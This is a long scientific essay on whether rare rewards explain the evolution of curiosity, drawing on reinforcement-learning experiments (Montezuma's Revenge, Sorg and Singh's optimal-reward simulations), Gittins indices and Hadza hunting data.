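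Credit assignment is easy here because a successful attempt contains only correct actions. Most successes in nature also include actions that didn't help. A fox that catches a hare has also sniffed at a burrow, crossed a stream and changed direction a dozen times that evening. Frequent feedback makes it feasible to work out which actions mattered. Suppose an animal eats each of eight plants on a random half of days, and one of them always makes it ill. Each day it has an even chance of ruling out any particular harmless plant, either by eating it and staying well or by not eating it and falling ill. After six days there is about a 90 per cent chance that only the harmful plant remains. With only one clear result a month, the same process would take half a year.

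### The baby and the sweets

The great tits only had to find out which of two options gave more reward. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, argues that when rewards are hard to find, the main difficulty is discovering a few of them and some rough way of getting them. The learner has no strategy to fine-tune until it has done this.

His example is a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of some kitchen furniture. The baby can't stand up, crawls badly and can hardly judge how high the box is. An older child would push a chair across and climb on it, but this baby has no idea what a tool is and sees chairs as obstacles. He can't estimate how likely the chair plan is to work because he can't conceive of it.

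The baby could instead use his distance from the sweets as a reward, which would give him feedback with every movement. But following that reward would take him to the foot of the furniture, where he would stretch out an arm and be stuck. Fetching a chair may mean moving away from the sweets first. Oudeyer calls rewards like this deceptive, because small improvements lead the learner away from the best solution. He thinks the baby would do better to forget the sweets, go back to playing, and return some months later when he can walk, push chairs and climb.

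The baby is a thought experiment, but Oudeyer also describes a robot that Forestier and colleagues put in a similar position. It sat in front of two joysticks, one of which moved a toy crane that could push a ball beyond the robot's reach. If the robot had been rewarded only when the ball moved, it would have taken far too long to earn a reward by moving at random, since most of its movements didn't even touch a joystick. Forestier and colleagues let it set its own goals and spend its time on those where it was improving fastest. It began by practising with its hand and knocked the joysticks by accident. It then practised with the joysticks, discovered the crane, and was moving the ball within a few hours, although nobody had given it that goal.

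This supports Oudeyer's claim that a learner can solve a problem sooner by ignoring it, but the set-up was favourable because each skill made the next one easier to discover by chance. A robot with the same curiosity would not have had this advantage if the ball had moved only in response to a movement unrelated to anything else it was practising.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, the best-known demonstration of rare rewards was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari video game from the 1980s. The player guides an explorer through the rooms of a temple and scores nothing until the explorer has climbed and jumped to a key. The player can lose a life by making one mistake on the way. Many learning programs try actions at random and repeat whatever brings points, so in this game they had almost nothing to repeat. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the highest score across several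 stages of training for Rainbow, a widely used program of this kind, was 544 points, compared with 4,753 for a human player.

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* separates the problem of finding rewards from the problem of learning from them. Its program started each practice game from a moment in one recorded demonstration, so it had much less to discover. This let it learn the game, and OpenAI concluded that exploration had been the harder problem.

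Other researchers added a bonus for situations the program finds unfamiliar. One such method, random network distillation, reached 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* but scored −3 in *Pitfall!*, where rewards are very sparse and rooms look alike. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most programs with intrinsic rewards like this one fail to score at all in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The paper's own method, which rewards progress in learning, began to improve within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

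The strongest recent result comes from a program that isn't trained on a reward for novelty. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game side by side and play each one more or less at random for a few steps. They pick the copy with the most points, breaking ties in favour of the least familiar situation, and use its position to restart the copies where the player has died. A second program then learns to play from the best runs. It averaged 196,312 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, whereas Go-Explore, an earlier method that also searches without a novelty reward, had scored 43,791.

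This matters for the evolutionary argument because it separates detecting novelty from enjoying it. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the measure of unfamiliarity, exploration failed, so the search must detect what is new, but it doesn't have to turn novelty into a reward that shapes habits. However, the search depends on restoring saved positions. An animal that falls from a branch can't reappear there uninjured. It has to make its own way back to the edge of what it knows, so it needs a motive to go there.

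General-purpose AI models now offer another way to tackle such games. *Exploration with Foundation Models* reports that GPT-4o correctly identified the goal of fetching the key but scored zero because it couldn't carry out the moves. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, every leading model scored below 1 per cent at the launch in March 2026 (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These models have absorbed an enormous amount of human writing, so they are poor stand-ins for a young animal that starts with almost nothing.

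### How rare are rewards in real lives?

Hunting large animals may be the closest thing in human life to the ten-step problem. The Hadza are a people of northern Tanzania, several hundred of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering. *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work* (Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones, 2014) reports that men in the camps studied took 71 large animals (species of 40 kilograms or more) in 2,072 hunter-days. The average hunter had a 3.4 per cent chance of success on any day, which works out to one animal every 29 days. In a later sample collected by Wood and Marlowe, the chance was 2 per cent, and at one camp the men spent 340 hunter-days without taking a large animal.

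It is hard to learn much from a reward this rare. Suppose one way of stalking doubles a hunter's daily chance of success from 3.4 to 6.8 per cent. If he tries each method for 100 days, the worse method still has roughly a one in six chance of doing at least as well as the better one.

Hunters get feedback even when they don't make a kill. *Hadza Men's Follows, 1985–1986* (O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones, 2024) draws on 570 hours spent accompanying Hadza men out of camp. The men often pursued large game but caught little of it. Every pursuit, though, could show a hunter whether the animal had noticed him or his arrow had hit. This feedback is useful to someone who already knows that staying unnoticed and hitting the animal help him get meat, but a beginner needs some other reason to care about it.

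Large game is a rare reward for the Hadza, but food in general is not. Hawkes and colleagues found that women carried home four to six kilograms of berries almost every day when fruit was in season, and dug up tubers at about two kilograms an hour. They say that foraging women "never fail to acquire plant food when they want to". The men could do the same, and they gather plants for themselves while they are out. Hawkes and colleagues think that men concentrate on big game partly because they compete for standing, while Wood and Marlowe think they hunt to feed their families.

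Hunting can also succeed far more often than this. *Wild meat hunting and use by sedentarised Baka Pygmies in southeastern Cameroon* covers 1,946 hunting trips, with a median length of eight hours and a median return of one carcass. In long-term records from the Budongo forest in Uganda, chimpanzees succeeded in 90 per cent of hunts. But observers easily miss failed hunts, and *Variation in hunting behaviour in neighbouring chimpanzee communities in the Budongo forest* reports success in only 8 of 19 hunts (42 per cent) when a researcher followed individual animals and noted all hunting. *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* gives daily success rates of about 85 per cent when the animals had patrolled for prey beforehand and 47 per cent when they hadn't.

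These numbers mostly describe animals and people who already know how to hunt, but the argument is about how they learned. A beginner would do much worse. A young mammal may get frequent primary reward by drinking milk many times a day, but this reinforces suckling, not hunting. The argument therefore depends on how often the learner's own attempts at a skill lead to reward, rather than on the total number of rewards per day.

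Animals can learn plenty without curiosity. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, points out that extrinsic motivations such as hunger take effect at once, go away when the animal has got what it needs, and come back when it runs short. An animal can learn every day from eating which foods satisfy it, and a child can learn about fire within a second from a single burn. Hunger can also make an animal search for food, but it doesn't ease as the animal gets nearer, so the animal can't use it to tell which of ten steps was right.

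Safety and sex fit the premise of rare rewards better than food does. On most days a careless animal survives just as a careful one does, so it learns nothing about the predator it hasn't met. An animal that fails to escape can't learn from its mistake. Pain and near misses give some warning, but not of every danger. Animals mate only once they mature, so mating can't reward anything a juvenile does, even if the fighting or courtship skills that win mates take years to develop.

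### Four ways to bridge the gap

Selection could give an animal at least four kinds of help with a distant reward. They would perform very differently in the ten-step example:

| What the animal has | Attempts needed | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An instinct for the whole route | 1 | The route stays the same for many generations |
| A liking for a sign halfway along | About 2,000 on average | The sign still leads to food |
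| A tendency to copy others | 1, if it copies perfectly | Somebody nearby knows the route |
| A reward for exploring | At most 31 | The route lasts long enough to learn, and mistakes aren't fatal |

An instinct is the easiest solution for the animal, which has nothing to learn. But the instinct has to evolve first, and rewards are sparse for natural selection too. If reaching food takes ten steps, a mutant that gets nine right eats no more than one that gets none right. A long instinct is therefore likely to evolve only if shorter versions of it were already useful.

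An animal that likes a sign halfway to the food can learn the route in two parts. Acting at random, it needs 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts on average to reach the sign and, once it has learned the way there, another 1,024 to get from the sign to the food. With an inborn liking for a sign at every step, it would need only about 40 attempts altogether. But liking the wrong signs can make learning harder. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) compares three small mazes with the same layout and best route. One has a reward only at the goal, and the other two have small extra rewards along the way. The extra rewards make learning easier in one of these two mazes and harder in the other, much as closeness to the sweets misleads the baby. Selection can remove misleading likings over many generations, but only if the same signs keep appearing.

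An animal can avoid searching by copying another that already knows the way, as OpenAI's program largely did with a recorded demonstration. But in a new habitat there may be nobody to copy, and even in an old one, some animal must have found the route first. Copying also works poorly for anything the learner can't see. Oudeyer notes that a baby watching people stand up can't see which muscles they are using.

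A reward for exploring works rather like a liking for a sign at every step, except that selection doesn't have to know in advance what the signs will be. Any place the animal hasn't visited will do. Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, give the example of a monkey looking for scarce fruit in a dense tree. If it picks branches at random, it will keep going back to ones that have no fruit. It will do better if it also finds unfamiliar branches rewarding. Researchers can express this by adding a term for novelty to the usual equation for the value of a situation:

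V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] + βN(s) ]

Here s is the monkey's present situation, a is an action, and R(s, a) is the fruit it expects to get immediately. E[V(s′)] is the average value of its next situation, and γ discounts the future as before. N(s) is the novelty of the present situation, and β sets how much novelty counts compared with fruit. Because the value of each situation includes the value of what comes next, a familiar branch becomes attractive if it leads to unfamiliar ones. This gets the monkey through the first six steps to the seventh. As the monkey visits a place more often, N(s) shrinks and the attraction fades.

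However, this reward is just as high for new places that don't lead to food. With four options at each step, this wastes little time. With a hundred, the exploring animal could need 5,500 actions to find the food, and an inborn liking that steered it towards the food would be far more efficient. Exploring also keeps the animal away from feeding and exposes it to danger, which the ten-step example leaves out.

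A reward for exploring has the advantage when the useful steps differ from place to place or from one generation to the next, but stay the same long enough for an individual to learn them and benefit. If the steps stay the same for thousands of generations, selection can build them into instincts or specific likings, and exploring wastes time. If they change too fast, they aren't worth learning. The exploring animal needs about 92 actions on average to find the food, so if the route changed every hundred actions, it would often have to start again before it had eaten. Even when conditions favour exploring, copying neighbours who already know the way may take less effort.

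Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, reach a similar view, citing simulations by Singh and colleagues in which a reward for learning itself could outperform more specific adaptations when surroundings changed quickly. They add that a changing world isn't enough by itself, because where competition for survival is intense, they expect fear to override curiosity and animals to avoid risk.

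## Could a good planner explore without being curious?

In the ten-step example, an animal that tests untried actions reaches the food much sooner than one that acts at random. But it could test them without enjoying it, because it works out that it will eat more over its lifetime if it knows the route. If animals can plan like this, rare rewards don't explain why selection would make exploring rewarding in itself. The fourth premise of the sparse-reward argument, that planning does not fill the gap, would then be false.

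### What information is worth

Suppose an animal knows a bush that gives 0.5 units of food on every visit. Beside it stands a tree that the animal has never tried. Four in ten trees of this kind give 1 unit on every visit, and the other six never give anything. The tree is worth 0.4 on average, so an animal with one visit left loses 0.1 on average by trying it. An animal with ten visits left should try the tree first. If the tree has fruit, the animal stays and collects 10 units. If it doesn't, the animal goes back to the bush for the other nine visits and collects 4.5. The average is

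0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7

compared with 5.0 for staying at the bush.

| Visits left | Bush every time | Tree first | Gain from trying the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | +0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | +1.7 |

Once the animal knows whether the tree has fruit, it gets an average of 0.7 units per visit instead of 0.5. Trying the tree therefore lowers the expected return by 0.1 on that visit and raises it by 0.2 on every later one. The expected gain from better later choices is called the value of information, and with nine visits left it comes to 1.8 units. Information that can't change a choice has no value. If the bush gave 1.2 units, for example, the animal would stay there whatever it learned about the tree.

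*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or lose 5 by crawling to a nearby bush. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten there is something better close by. A caterpillar that gives enough weight to later meals should check the bush, because it can stay if the food is better and otherwise go back to the weed for good. If it cares mostly about the next meal, it should stay on the weed.

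An ideal planner might look curious, but it would explore selectively. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that optimal exploration ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect future rewards. The planner would leave the toy car on the floor unless knowing about rattles was likely to be useful later.

### A bonus for the short-sighted

An animal that considers only its next visit never tries the new tree, because it expects 0.4 units of food there and 0.5 elsewhere. If it also enjoys novelty, and that pleasure is worth more than 0.1 units of food to it, it tries the tree and gets an average total of 6.7 units over ten visits. This pleasure has to be a primary reward, since an animal that never tries new trees can't learn that trying them leads to more food.

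The same pleasure makes the animal try a new tree when it has only one visit left, and then it loses 0.1 on average. A good planner wouldn't make this mistake, but the loss is small compared with the gain of 1.7 when ten visits remain. If animals met new trees only in these two situations, the pleasure would raise their average food intake unless more than 94 per cent of the encounters came at the last visit. That threshold would be much lower if some trees were poisonous. The animal would do better if the pleasure faded as it had less time left to use what it learned.

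This is the kind of correction Samuelson and Swinkels describe. The pleasure makes up for a benefit that the animal's own estimate leaves out. Lidayan and colleagues give a similar account of intrinsic rewards in artificial learners. Common learning algorithms ignore the value of information, and a reward for novelty can compensate, but it misleads the learner when novelty is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a bonus that never fades can keep a learner from settling on the best behaviour.

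### Why perfect planning is out of reach

The animal learned everything about the tree from one visit. Suppose instead that it has two trees to choose from, each with fruit on some visits but not others. Every visit has four possible outcomes (either tree, with or without fruit), so ten visits can unfold in 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. A perfect planner has to decide what it would do next for each of these sequences. It can save work by remembering only how often each tree had fruit and how often it didn't, which leaves 286 combinations after ten visits. With 20 trees and 100 visits, though, there are more than 10³⁴ combinations.

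For a long time this problem seemed impossible to solve. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, repeat a story about a well-known researcher who insisted that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved". John Gittins solved an important version, in which the choices go on for ever and later rewards count for less. His method gives each option a number, the Gittins index, which depends on that option alone. The index is the guaranteed reward per choice that would make an agent indifferent between taking that reward for ever and trying the option first. The agent picks the option with the highest index.

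For the tree that either always or never has fruit, the index g satisfies

g = 0.4 + 0.6γg

With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the index g is about 0.87. The animal should therefore try the tree unless the bush gives more than 0.87 units per visit, even though the tree's average yield is less than half of that. If γ is zero, meaning the animal is completely short-sighted, g falls to 0.4.

Working out the index takes more than looking one step ahead. In an example from Scully and Terenin, a searcher has something worth 10 and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each, but can keep only one prize. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. After costs, opening only the first box would add 1 on average, compared with 0.6 for the second. But a searcher who can open both should start with the second, which has the higher index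 (13, compared with 12). Starting with the second box gives 11.4 on average after costs, and starting with the first gives 11.3. The difference is small here, but looking only one step ahead can do far worse in other cases.

The Gittins index is optimal only under restrictive conditions. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, explains that it assumes options stay the same while the agent is elsewhere. But berries ripen and rivals eat them whether or not the animal is there. When options can change like this, computer scientists think no method can find the best choices quickly in every case, even if all the changes are predictable. Good approximations often exist, including an index proposed by Peter Whittle.

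An animal also moves around, so each choice affects which options it will have next. The general solution is Bayes-optimal exploration, which treats the agent's beliefs as part of its situation:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γE[V(s′, b′)] ]

Here b stands for what the agent believes about its world and b′ for what it will believe after seeing the result of action a. The rest of the equation is the same as for the monkey in the fruit tree, but without the novelty term. Unfamiliar branches attract this agent only if what it learns there is likely to improve its later choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives this equation and calls it computationally intractable. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the number of combinations of situation and belief grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent plans.

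### Is approximate planning good enough?

*Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* concludes that humans and animals must use rules of thumb, because they can't find the perfect balance between exploring and exploiting what they know in any but the simplest cases. However, a rule of thumb needn't involve enjoying novelty, and could instead be a rough version of planning.

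Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, built a program that plans in this rough way. It picks one world that its beliefs allow, plays out an imagined future there, and repeats this up to 10,000 times before acting on the average result. It uses a bonus for neglected options, but only to decide which imagined futures to look at. On a maze problem it collected a total reward of 965, compared with 185 for a program that had a bonus for trying things it had seldom tried. On a much simpler problem the two programs scored 388 and 386. So a planner without intrinsic reward can do better than a learner with a simple one, sometimes by a large margin on harder problems. *Exploring replay* sets out a theory in which the brain plans exploration by replaying experience, which would give animals some of the same ability.

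Exploration can also arise without planning or curiosity. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to choose among three slot machines, rewarding it only for payouts. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it reached 0.70 when the machines stayed the same for an average of 30 rounds. It scored 0.04, indistinguishable from chance, when they changed after one round on average, and it also did no better than chance when its memory was too short. In a small maze with a hidden goal, it scored 0.67 under good conditions, though in some trials it never found the goal or wasted time walking into walls.

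Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, also argue that exploring helps only an agent that will meet similar situations again. They score a way of behaving by the best result it gives in several attempts. Suppose one of two options gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and there is a 0.75 probability that the first is the good one. An agent with one attempt should always choose the first. If the agent has two attempts, only the better result counts, and it must use the same odds both times, it does best by choosing the first option with probability 0.75. Programs trained on a score like this did better in a set of simple video games than a standard program with a bonus for behaving randomly.

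Both results suggest that selection could have built a habit of exploring without making exploration rewarding. But Rentschler and Roberts trained their model on records of random play, in which some attempts had already succeeded. Their maze had only sixteen squares, so reaching the goal by chance was much easier than opening a ten-step lock by chance. Guez and colleagues gave their program a description of the worlds it might be in. Oudeyer's baby, who can't conceive of using a chair to reach the sweets, has no such description. Faster planning wouldn't help him, since he would still be choosing among the possibilities he already knew.

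### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether an agent should have the same goal as its designer. They concluded that it often shouldn't if the agent is bounded, meaning it has limited time, memory, foresight or knowledge of its world. If we treat natural selection as the designer and an animal as the agent, the designer's goal is fitness and the agent's goal is the animal's rewards.

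In the first experiment, a simulated bird lived in a grid of nine squares, with three corridors that ended on the right. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the longest route to a worm took eight. When the worm was farther away than the bird could plan, every move looked equally good to a bird rewarded only for eating, so it moved at random.

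Sorg and colleagues then added a reward for taking an action that the bird hadn't recently taken in the same place. The reward function became

reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. They searched for the weights β₁ and β₂ that led to the most worms. At intermediate planning depths the extra reward helped a great deal, because it made the bird search systematically until the worm came within range. In some cases the bird did as well as, or better than, one that planned two steps further and cared only about food. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, which already behaved perfectly. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all either, since that bird acted at random whatever it found rewarding.

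In the next three experiments the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but had other limits. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per 10,000 steps:

| The bird's problem | Random moves | Rewarded only for food | Best designed reward | Best comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't see distant worms or remember where it has looked | 60 | Fewer than 1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| It can't tell two squares in a dark room apart | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
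| It doesn't understand how a fan blows it off course | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the first of these, the bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one moving at random. It probably kept checking a corridor where it had found worms before, because it couldn't remember that it had just found the corridor empty. The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. The worms kept moving, so the bird had to explore throughout its life. The reward for novelty made up for its poor memory by sending it to places it hadn't checked lately, where a bird with a good memory would have gone.

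With the dark room and the fan, the best reward function instead included a small bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried and a large penalty for places where its predictions kept failing. The bird learned to take the long way round rather than struggle with a room it couldn't understand. The weights that worked best in the dark room also worked well with the fan, giving 782 worms, so this kind of reward needn't be tuned to a single world. In the last experiment, a program had to swing a jointed arm above a line. A reward for raising the tip, which had nothing to do with curiosity, helped it in all but the crudest version.

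These experiments support the idea that an intrinsic reward can be useful because an agent is limited. They are weaker evidence that the reward has to be curiosity, because Sorg and colleagues built most of the small worlds themselves and chose candidate rewards that they thought would address each limit. The researchers conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from having a goal other than its designer's. Their results fit this conjecture but don't prove it.

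### Curiosity as a separate aim

All of this judges exploration by how much reward it eventually brings. Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, reject that assumption. They treat curiosity and reward-seeking as separate aims of equal importance, so that exploring doesn't have to justify itself by later rewards. A bee, for example, can collect pollen from the best flower it knows or look around purely to learn. Their rule is that it should pursue whichever currently offers more value. In the simple version they simulated, an animal seeks reward when

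last reward ≥ last amount learned − boredom threshold

and otherwise goes wherever it expects to learn most. The amount learned is how much the last observation changed the animal's memory. The boredom threshold stops it from chasing ever smaller scraps of information.

Peterson and Verstynen compared this rule with other strategies on several versions of the bandit problem, including one in which the best option paid out 2 per cent of the time and the other nine 1 per cent. The rule collected about as much reward as the best of the other strategies, or slightly more, although its exploration never aimed at reward. It had a large advantage in only one task, where the best option got worse over the first 20 trials before recovering and the other strategies did little better than chance. Its results also depended less on choosing good settings. In a simulated search for food by scent, it reached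 the same level of performance sooner than a learner that combined reward with an exploration bonus.

These are good results for so simple a rule, but they don't remove the trade-off for an animal whose curiosity has to raise its fitness. Peterson and Verstynen say their approach is a sleight of hand, because it replaces a problem nobody can solve with a related one that they can. Their rule is optimal for an animal that values learning for its own sake, and they assume this value instead of deriving it.

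The rule also needs an exchange rate between food and knowledge. A visit to the untried tree would teach the animal 0.97 bits. The bush gives 0.5 units of food, so an animal with a low boredom threshold would try the tree, even if it had only one visit left. If we measured food in units a tenth the size, the bush would give 5 and the animal would stay there. Selection would have to set the exchange rate and the boredom threshold, and it would favour settings that left more descendants. Peterson and Verstynen say that they can't yet derive the right threshold for a given environment.

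Their theory predicts that the presence of a reward won't change how an animal explores. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, expect the opposite. In their model, curiosity about something is

p × e⁻ʰ

where p is the chance that the learner will need to know about it and h is how often the learner has met it. If the learner is equally likely to need everything, the newest things are the most interesting. If familiar things are more likely to come up again, curiosity is highest for things the learner knows moderately well.

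To test this, Dubey and Griffiths gave 298 people 40 trivia questions and let them see any answer by waiting ten seconds. They then took a quiz that paid 8 cents for each correct answer. For some people, the quiz favoured questions they had felt confident about, and for others it drew questions at random. As the model predicted, confidence affected which answers people chose to see differently in the two groups. But someone who waits for an answer because it may earn money is planning, at least in part, so the experiment is weak evidence about curiosity without a practical aim.

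### Rare rewards and a bounded agent

An agent with unlimited foresight, memory and computing power, and sensible expectations about its world, would explore whenever that was worthwhile, however rare its rewards were. The third and fourth premises of the sparse-reward argument therefore have to work together. Extrinsic rewards must be too rare for the particular learner to discover what it needs, and the learner must be unable to work out well enough when exploring is worthwhile. Every real animal has limits of this kind, so the revised premise is easy to believe in general. It is harder to apply to a given species, because the best reward depends on which limits the animal has. For example, the bird that forgot where it had looked needed a taste for novelty, while the bird in the dark room mostly needed a dislike of places it couldn't predict.

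Selection could also have reduced the limits themselves. In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, looking two steps further ahead could help the bird as much as the extra reward did. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likings are easier to adjust than knowledge, which is one reason to expect the reward to evolve first. But this doesn't rule out better planning, and an animal could have evolved some of each.

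## Does selection for fitness produce a reward for exploring?

A taste for novelty can make up for short foresight or a poor memory, but selection might have favoured some other taste. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to test this by simulation. They take a learner, a range of worlds and a measure of fitness, and search for the reward function that makes the learner fittest. Singh and colleagues extended the framework in a longer 2010 paper.

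### The best reward for a given learner

The framework has four parts. The agent, A, includes how the learner remembers, plans and learns, but not what it finds rewarding. R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. P is a probability distribution over the worlds it might be born into. The fitness function, F, scores a complete life, for example by the number of meals eaten or young produced.

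To score one reward function r, a researcher would:

1. draw a world w from P
2. put a newborn agent with reward function r into that world and let it learn for a lifetime
3. calculate the fitness of the life it led
4. repeat this for many worlds and average the results.

The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the life that agent A leads with reward function r in world w, and E averages over worlds and over chance events within a life. The agent has no information about F and tries to collect as much reward as it can.

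The untried tree shows how this works. Suppose that half of all animals meet the tree with one visit left and half with ten, and that novelty, if they enjoy it, is worth slightly more than 0.1 units of food to them. Their average food intake is then:

| Animal | One visit left | Ten visits left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, likes food | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| Short-sighted, likes food and novelty | 0.4 | 6.7 | 3.55 |
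| Good planner, likes food | 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.60 |
| Good planner, likes food and novelty | 0.4 | 6.7 | 3.55 |

If these two reward functions are the only candidates, the one that rewards novelty is best for the short-sighted animal, and the other is best for the planner. So the optimal reward function depends on the learner as well as on the worlds and the measure of fitness.

Singh and colleagues require R to include a fitness-based reward function, which rewards exactly the events that raise fitness. By definition, the optimal reward function can't do worse than this one. The simulations were needed to find out whether it does better, by how much, and what it rewards.

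The framework has two searches, one inside the other. The outer search represents natural selection and compares reward functions across many lives. The inner search is the agent's learning during one life. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what all the worlds have in common, and the value function to capture what is particular to the agent's world.

### Water that adds no fitness

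In the first simulation, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from world to world but stay the same throughout a life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so an agent that walks seven steps from the water to the food has about an even chance of arriving thirsty.

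Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst carries a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in a hungry agent. When the penalty was too large, agents kept drinking and didn't eat often enough.

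An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that water is useful, since water leads to food. But the meals it would have to learn from come many steps after the drink, and often don't come at all because it gets thirsty again first. The penalty for thirst gives it a signal as soon as it drinks. This shows that selection for one thing can produce a reward for another, although a dislike of thirst isn't curiosity.

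### Ten thousand steps without food

The second simulation is closer to play. The same grid now has boxes in two of its corners, which makes six possible worlds. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat immediately or the food escapes. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds one to fitness.

Singh and colleagues ran this in two versions. In one, the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in the first half of its life could raise its fitness directly. They tried 54,000 reward functions based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues give the best ones:

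| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

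In both versions, a hungry agent did better by opening a box than by leaving it shut. When food came late, opening a box was still slightly unpleasant, but less unpleasant than anything else a hungry agent could do. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and when food arrived it was ready to eat at nearly its full rate. An agent with the best fitness-based reward function still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

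Going back and forth between the boxes was also useful. A box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box is usually shorter, so in most worlds an agent that moves between them eats more than one that stays at a single box. The agent with the best fitness-based reward function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat.

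A temporary liking for boxes might not have been enough. Singh and colleagues compare the best reward functions with shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. A shaping reward has the same effect as starting life with favourable expectations, which experience gradually corrects. Unlike a primary reward, a liking of this kind could fade during the 10,000 steps without food, and the agent could then stop opening boxes before doing so became worthwhile.

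The result fits the idea that play prepares a young animal for later life, but it doesn't show selection producing curiosity. The reward functions didn't depend on what the agent had done before, so they couldn't reward novelty, and opening a box was as rewarding the thousandth time as the first. The agent is more like a child who goes down the same slide thirty times than one who takes a toy car apart. It has an inborn liking for opening boxes, which works because food comes in boxes in all six worlds.

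Even the fitness-based agents explored, but for a different reason. The best fitness-based reward functions gave a small negative reward, −0.005 or −0.01, for every hungry step. The agent began life with its estimates of each action's value close to zero. Once it had tried an action and stayed hungry, its estimate for that action fell, so actions it hadn't tried looked better. This small, constant penalty was enough to make it try new things without any reward for doing so. An agent that got zero for being hungry lacked this incentive and did far worse.

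### One worm or four hundred

Only the third simulation included a reward that depended on the agent's past. It used a bird much like the one in Sorg and colleagues' experiments that couldn't see distant worms or remember where it had looked. Singh and colleagues looked for the best combination of the same two rewards, one for eating and one for actions not taken recently. Over lives of 10,000 steps in 200 worlds, the average results were:

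| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

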